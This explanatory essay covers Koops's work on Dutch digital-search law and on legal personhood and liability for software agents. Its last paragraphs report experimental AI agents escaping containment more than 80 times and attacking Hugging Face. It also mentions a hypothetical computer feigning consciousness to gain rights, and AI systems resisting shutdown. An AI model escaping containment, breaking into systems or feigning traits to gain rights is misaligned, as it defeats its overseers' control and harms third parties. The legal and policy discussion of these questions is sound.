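The prosecution service took part in the Koops Committee's work. *Beschouwing rapport Commissie-Koops* (Oerlemans, 2018) discusses how the committee's report treats seizure, open sources and data analysis.

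### Koops's later proposals with Stevens

Koops was not satisfied with the bill either. Stevens and Koops predicted in 2021 that the new Code would be out of date within ten years, and probably on the day it took effect. The drafters had tried to list every known method of investigation. One provision let the police order a suspect to take off "one or both shoes". Another let them make him write a text so that experts could compare his handwriting, but not type one so that they could recognise his typing.

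Stevens and Koops wanted more open wording, with details in lower regulations that the government could change quickly. The bill applied the committee's criterion only to data in or from computers. Stevens and Koops suggested extending it to many secret methods of investigation, perhaps to all police powers. If software became able to build a psychological profile from someone's public posts, for example, the police would need higher approval even without a new law.

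They also suggested a safety-net clause that would let the police use a method the Code did not clearly regulate, with an investigating judge's permission and under strict conditions. The Supreme Court would preferably rule on the method soon afterwards. A similar clause in a later proposal for the Code covers methods closely related to an existing power and requires the government to introduce a specific bill within three years of the Supreme Court's approval.

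Such a clause gives the police more freedom, but Stevens and Koops thought the alternative was worse, because police and prosecutors already looked for creative ways to fit new methods into old powers, sometimes with too few safeguards.

### The new Code and the court rulings of 2024 and 2025

The bill adopted the committee's central criterion for searches of digital data and abandoned the seizure of data. Some related powers came into use early. *Inhoudelijke rapportage Boek 2* (Stevens and Fedorova, 2023) describes pilot projects under an act of June 2022 that let the police read messages arriving on a phone after they have seized it. The government acted less on the committee's advice to regulate the collection and later use of data together. The Code still deals mainly with collection, and the government postponed its reform of the separate act on police data.

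The new Code was still not in force in 2026, so the police continued to work under the Code of 1926. Meanwhile the courts had changed the rules for phones.

In October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the *Landeck* case. Austrian police had found a man with cannabis, taken his phone and tried to get into it without permission from a prosecutor or a judge. The Court allowed phone searches for less serious crimes too, but required a court or an independent authority to approve beforehand any search that could seriously intrude on privacy, except in properly justified urgent cases.

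The Dutch Supreme Court tightened its rules on phone searches in March 2025, in the case of a man accused of phishing. The police had examined his smartphone without approval from a prosecutor, a court or any other authority, which the Supreme Court's earlier judgments had allowed if the intrusion was limited, according to *Netherlands / Supreme Court / 22/03889*, a summary by the EU's human rights agency, FRA. The police may still make limited searches without approval. If they can foresee a more than limited intrusion, they now need approval from an investigating judge, because a prosecutor is not independent enough.

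For phones, this removes the middle level of the committee's scheme. In 2018, the detectives looking for drug messages in a few apps could have relied on a prosecutor's approval, but they now need a judge's if the search would reveal more than a limited part of the suspect's life. This change shows that the judges' complaint of 2018 was well founded, although the threshold between a minor and a more serious search remains.

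The Koops Committee had expected judges to be needed only in exceptional cases. It had also warned that judges would probably have to do more as people stored more of their lives as data, and that the courts would need extra capacity.

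## Who should answer when a software agent causes harm?

It can be hard to establish who is responsible when a program acts by itself, for example by agreeing to a contract that its owner has never seen. In *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (2010), Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle considered whether the law should sometimes treat such a program as a person, so that others could bring claims against the program itself.

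The article grew out of FIDIS, an EU-funded research network on identity in the information society. In 2008 FIDIS produced a first report on the legal status of pseudonyms, avatars and software agents, based on continental European law. FIDIS's *Bridging the accountability gap* (2009) added robots and more literature from common-law countries. It also included the text of the article, which an American law journal published in 2010.

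### The accountability gap

Koops and his co-authors are concerned with things that act at a growing distance from their principal, the person or company behind them. They discuss pseudonyms, such as an eBay seller's user name; avatars, which represent players in a virtual world; software agents, which carry out tasks without the user stepping in; and robots. If a software agent causes damage, the injured party may not know whether to sue its programmer, its seller or its user, and may be unable to find any of them.

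Koops and his co-authors took the term "accountability gap" from Andreas Matthias, who wrote a German dissertation in 2007 on machines as bearers of rights. Matthias used it for accidents in which nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible.

Koops and colleagues use the term more broadly, which conflates two problems. A fraudster using an eBay pseudonym has full control over what he does and is legally liable, but the buyer cannot find him. When a self-learning program causes harm, the buyer may know who owns it and still doubt whether the owner deserves the blame. Better ways of tracing people would solve the first problem, but would not settle who is to blame for the program.

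### Three grades of agent

How far a principal can foresee what his agent will do depends on the kind of agent. The article distinguishes three:

- An automatic agent follows fixed instructions.
- An autonomic agent can change its own program to reach a goal better, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. It does not need to be conscious.
- An autonomous agent sets its own goals and rules and can reflect on its actions, which requires self-consciousness. The authors wrote that no such machine existed.

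An automatic shopping program might order ink whenever the printer runs low. An autonomic one might discover that ink is cheaper at night and rewrite its buying strategy. An autonomous one could decide to stop shopping. Most of what engineers call autonomous would be autonomic or even automatic by these definitions.

Koops and his co-authors admitted that the border between automatic and autonomic agents may be arbitrary, because a complex program with fixed instructions can also behave unpredictably. Many current agents built on language models are hard to classify for this reason. The model usually stays the same while the agent works, so the agent might count as automatic, yet it can write plans and code that nobody foresaw. For liability, it probably matters more whether the owner could have predicted the harm than whether the program rewrote itself.

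### Limited and full personhood

Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties. It does not require a mind, since companies have it, as do ships in some legal systems. Koops and colleagues distinguish limited from full legal personhood. A limited legal person can make contracts and pay damages or administrative fines. A full legal person can also be guilty of a crime and claim fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. Guilt requires more than the money to pay damages, because the guilty party must have been able to understand what it was doing and to act differently.

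For both forms, they started from the work of the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum. In 1992 Solum imagined a program that manages a trust, a sum of money that a trustee looks after for somebody else. At first the program advises a human trustee, then the trustee has to follow its advice, and finally the program replaces the trustee. Solum thought insurance could cover the program's mistakes, but that a human should take over when something unforeseen happened. The three authors were slightly more optimistic, because an autonomic agent can adjust its own rules to new circumstances, but they still doubted that it could make moral choices.

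Matthias went further than Solum, arguing that machines could earn money, take out insurance and learn from court decisions. He thought courts could even punish them, since this might satisfy the victim. Koops and his co-authors found him convincing on contracts and damages but not on punishment, because retribution in criminal law does not depend on how the victim feels.

They also discussed the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who sees personhood as a way for society to deal with things it cannot predict, and would extend it to software agents and some animals. They agreed that personhood can come in degrees, but called it a mistake to grant it to trees and animals, which cannot explain their behaviour in court. This argument is weak, because earlier in the article they had dismissed a similar objection to software by pointing out that it applies to companies and funds too.

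### A strategy in three stages

In the short term, Koops and his co-authors proposed extending existing law. A court can treat the agent as a tool and hold that anyone who uses it generally intends to be bound by the contracts it makes. Legislatures can add special rules for electronic agents, as some had already done. Owners who want to limit their risk can set up a company to act as the agent's principal.

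If agents later become too unpredictable for this, the legislature could introduce strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. A public register, an idea from earlier writers on computer contracts, would show who is behind each agent or which insurer will pay. The agent might itself become a limited legal person and pay damages from small commissions on its transactions, probably together with insurance. The American lawyer Curtis Karnow had proposed in 1996 that insurance should pay even when nobody can establish what caused the harm.

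Machines would gain full personhood only if they became self-conscious. They could then also claim "posthuman" rights, the authors' term for human rights extended to beings that are not human. FIDIS's *Human enhancement, robots, and the fight for human rights* illustrates this with a scenario in which 800,000 robots and androids demonstrate in Trafalgar Square in 2079. One android complains that its built-in off button is humiliating.

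The two versions of the text differ in how firmly they support limited personhood. In the summary of the FIDIS report, Koops and his co-authors give their own view that it is probably a good solution sooner or later, and perhaps sooner for software agents. The conclusion of the 2010 article presents this as the majority view in the literature. In both versions, they considered existing law good enough for the agents of the time.

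### Who pays for the camera?

Koops and his co-authors ask what should happen if an agent, because of a bug, buys a camera outside its price range. The example illustrates what limited personhood would change, though they do not take it through their own stages. Suppose the owner set a limit of €300 and the agent orders a camera for €900.

Under the short-term approach, the agent is the owner's tool, so the contract is probably valid and he has to pay €900. He can try to recover his loss from the programmer or the company that sold him the agent, but he may have to prove there was a bug. The shop is well protected as long as it can find him. If he lives abroad, a lawsuit could easily cost more than the camera.

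Now suppose the agent is a registered legal person with €200 of its own and an insurance policy. The shop claims the price from the agent without having to prove that anyone was at fault. The agent pays €200 and the insurer pays the rest, while the owner loses only what he put in. If the register lists the €300 limit, a court might refuse the claim on the ground that the shop should have checked the register.

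Limited personhood therefore mainly protects the owner. The authors intended this, because they feared that people would not use agents if they had to carry all the risk. But the money still comes from commissions and insurance premiums, which the owner presumably pays. Insurance also works without personhood. Many countries require car owners to insure their cars, and accident victims receive compensation although no car is a legal person. Koops and colleagues ask in their conclusion whether limited personhood adds value over other solutions, but they leave the question open.

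### Agents that nobody can identify

Karnow had warned that agents may spread across a network and keep changing form, so that a court cannot tell which of them caused the damage. The three authors doubted that his own register could handle such agents, and they conceded that limited personhood has the same problem. Limited personhood might even make matters worse, because the victim could be left with a claim against an agent he cannot identify, while the principal escapes liability because nobody can locate him or because he denies that the agent acted in his name.

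Two German writers whom they discuss, Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner, proposed a partial answer: owners may use unregistered agents but remain fully liable for them. This gives honest owners a good reason to register. But an owner who hides will not register or insure his agent, so a register is least useful when the owner is hardest to find.

### How would a court recognise self-consciousness?

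Koops and colleagues argue that a machine needs self-consciousness for full personhood, because one can then call it to account and make it reflect on its actions as its own. They treat how to establish that a machine is self-conscious as a separate question, which they do not answer.

However, Solum had already considered a computer that pretends to be conscious in order to obtain rights. Koops and his co-authors reply that if a computer did this as a strategy, one would be tempted to infer that it had at least some kind of consciousness. This was reasonable in 2010 but is less persuasive now. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including people's explanations of their own behaviour. They can produce similar explanations, but this does not prove that they reflect on anything. A court that relied on such explanations could grant rights to a good imitation, and scientists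 do not agree on another test it could use instead.

Koops and his co-authors also waver on whether imitating self-consciousness would be enough. At one point they write of self-consciousness "or something that looks to their environment like self-consciousness". If the appearance is enough, the law can judge by behaviour; otherwise, full personhood depends on a question about consciousness that philosophers have not settled. Koops and his co-authors recognise that the law needs some assumption here, and suggest that autonomous action might exist only as a "productive illusion".

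### Later critics and defenders

The debate became political in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic person". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year. In 2020 Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), arguing that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability and that victims would have no effective way to hold an electronic person to account. In the camera example, the owner could give his agent €5 and no insurance, and let it order without limit.

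A defender can reply that people abuse companies in the same way, and that the law can require minimum capital or compulsory insurance. Courts can also sometimes make the owners of a sham company pay. Critics can answer that a company also has directors, who may lose their jobs or go to prison, and that nobody faces this threat if an agent has no human management.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein gave a different reason for personhood in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They fear that advanced AI systems with their own goals may come into conflict with people, partly because people can switch them off. If such systems could own property, make contracts and sue, they would have something to gain from peaceful trade. This argument does not require the systems to be conscious, but it does require that they have lasting goals and that courts could protect their property and enforce their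 debts. It also does not show that personhood would make it easier for victims to get compensation.

The critics have the better case on compensation for now. When a company runs the agent, the victim is usually better off suing the company, because it has more money than the agent. If nobody can find the principal, the agent is still unlikely to have money to compensate the victim.

### Koops's later work on robots

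Koops returned to the subject in RoboLaw, an EU research project on law and robotics. RoboLaw's *Other members of consortium* lists liability, the legal status of robots and robot rights among TILT's themes. In *Robotic Technologies and Fundamental Rights*, Koops, Di Carlo and colleagues (2013) expected robots to gain full rights only in the remote future, if ever. But they thought legislators could give software robots a limited legal status in the short to medium term. They added that this status might be a reason to grant these robots some fundamental rights, such as privacy or what they called "bytily" integrity.

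The project's main conclusions were more cautious. In *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (2017), Leenes, Palmerini, Koops and three colleagues pointed out that the phrase "regulating robots" is misleading, since the rules apply to the people who design, build or use them. They expected this to remain so at least until robots acquire a legal capacity to act, which might happen in the longer term.

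In 2010 the main reason for changing the law was that agents were becoming more independent. Leenes and colleagues argued instead that governments should decide which robots are socially desirable and adapt liability rules to them, and that a robot's independence does not in itself justify new rules. For self-driving cars, they suggested that insurance might be enough. For artificial limbs controlled by the brain, they considered exempting the producer from liability and compensating victims in another way, because a producer cannot foresee everything a person will do with a hand.

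This approach fits the camera example better than personhood does. A government that wants people to use shopping agents can limit the owner's liability directly and require insurance, without deciding what kind of being the agent is. Both RoboLaw articles are joint work, so they do not show whether Koops himself changed his mind.

### The law in December 2026

So far, legislatures have followed the first stage of the strategy and adapted existing law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Producers are liable for defective products even when they are not at fault, and courts must consider that a product may keep learning after it is sold. If a case is technically too complex for the victim to prove, a court may presume the defect or the causal link,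 which partly addresses Karnow's worry about causation.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help the owner of the €900 camera. Only human beings can claim under it, so a company whose computers an agent has attacked cannot. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault in other claims, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claims still depend on national law.

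Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and parts of nature. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and leave responsibility for harm with people and companies. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though it can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable.

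Also in California, experimental agents made by the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The case resembles Karnow's scenario because it would be very hard to determine which agent caused which part of the damage.

The state did not need to do so to sue. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. He accuses the company of testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a summary of press reports. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026)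 reports that he also accuses it of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI answers that the complaint singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The case concerns what the company did before and after the attack, so the agents' legal status does not affect it. But it will not settle who should compensate an agent's victims, because the state is asking for civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's business practices.

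The case could still show how wide the accountability gap is. Matthias's gap exists only if nobody had enough control over the machine, and Karnow's argument assumes that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Bonta calls the attack a "predictable result" of OpenAI's priorities. The state alleges that the company's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). If the state can prove that OpenAI knew of earlier escapes and could have stopped the tests, then the company could have foreseen and prevented the danger, even if it couldn't have predicted exactly what the agents would do.
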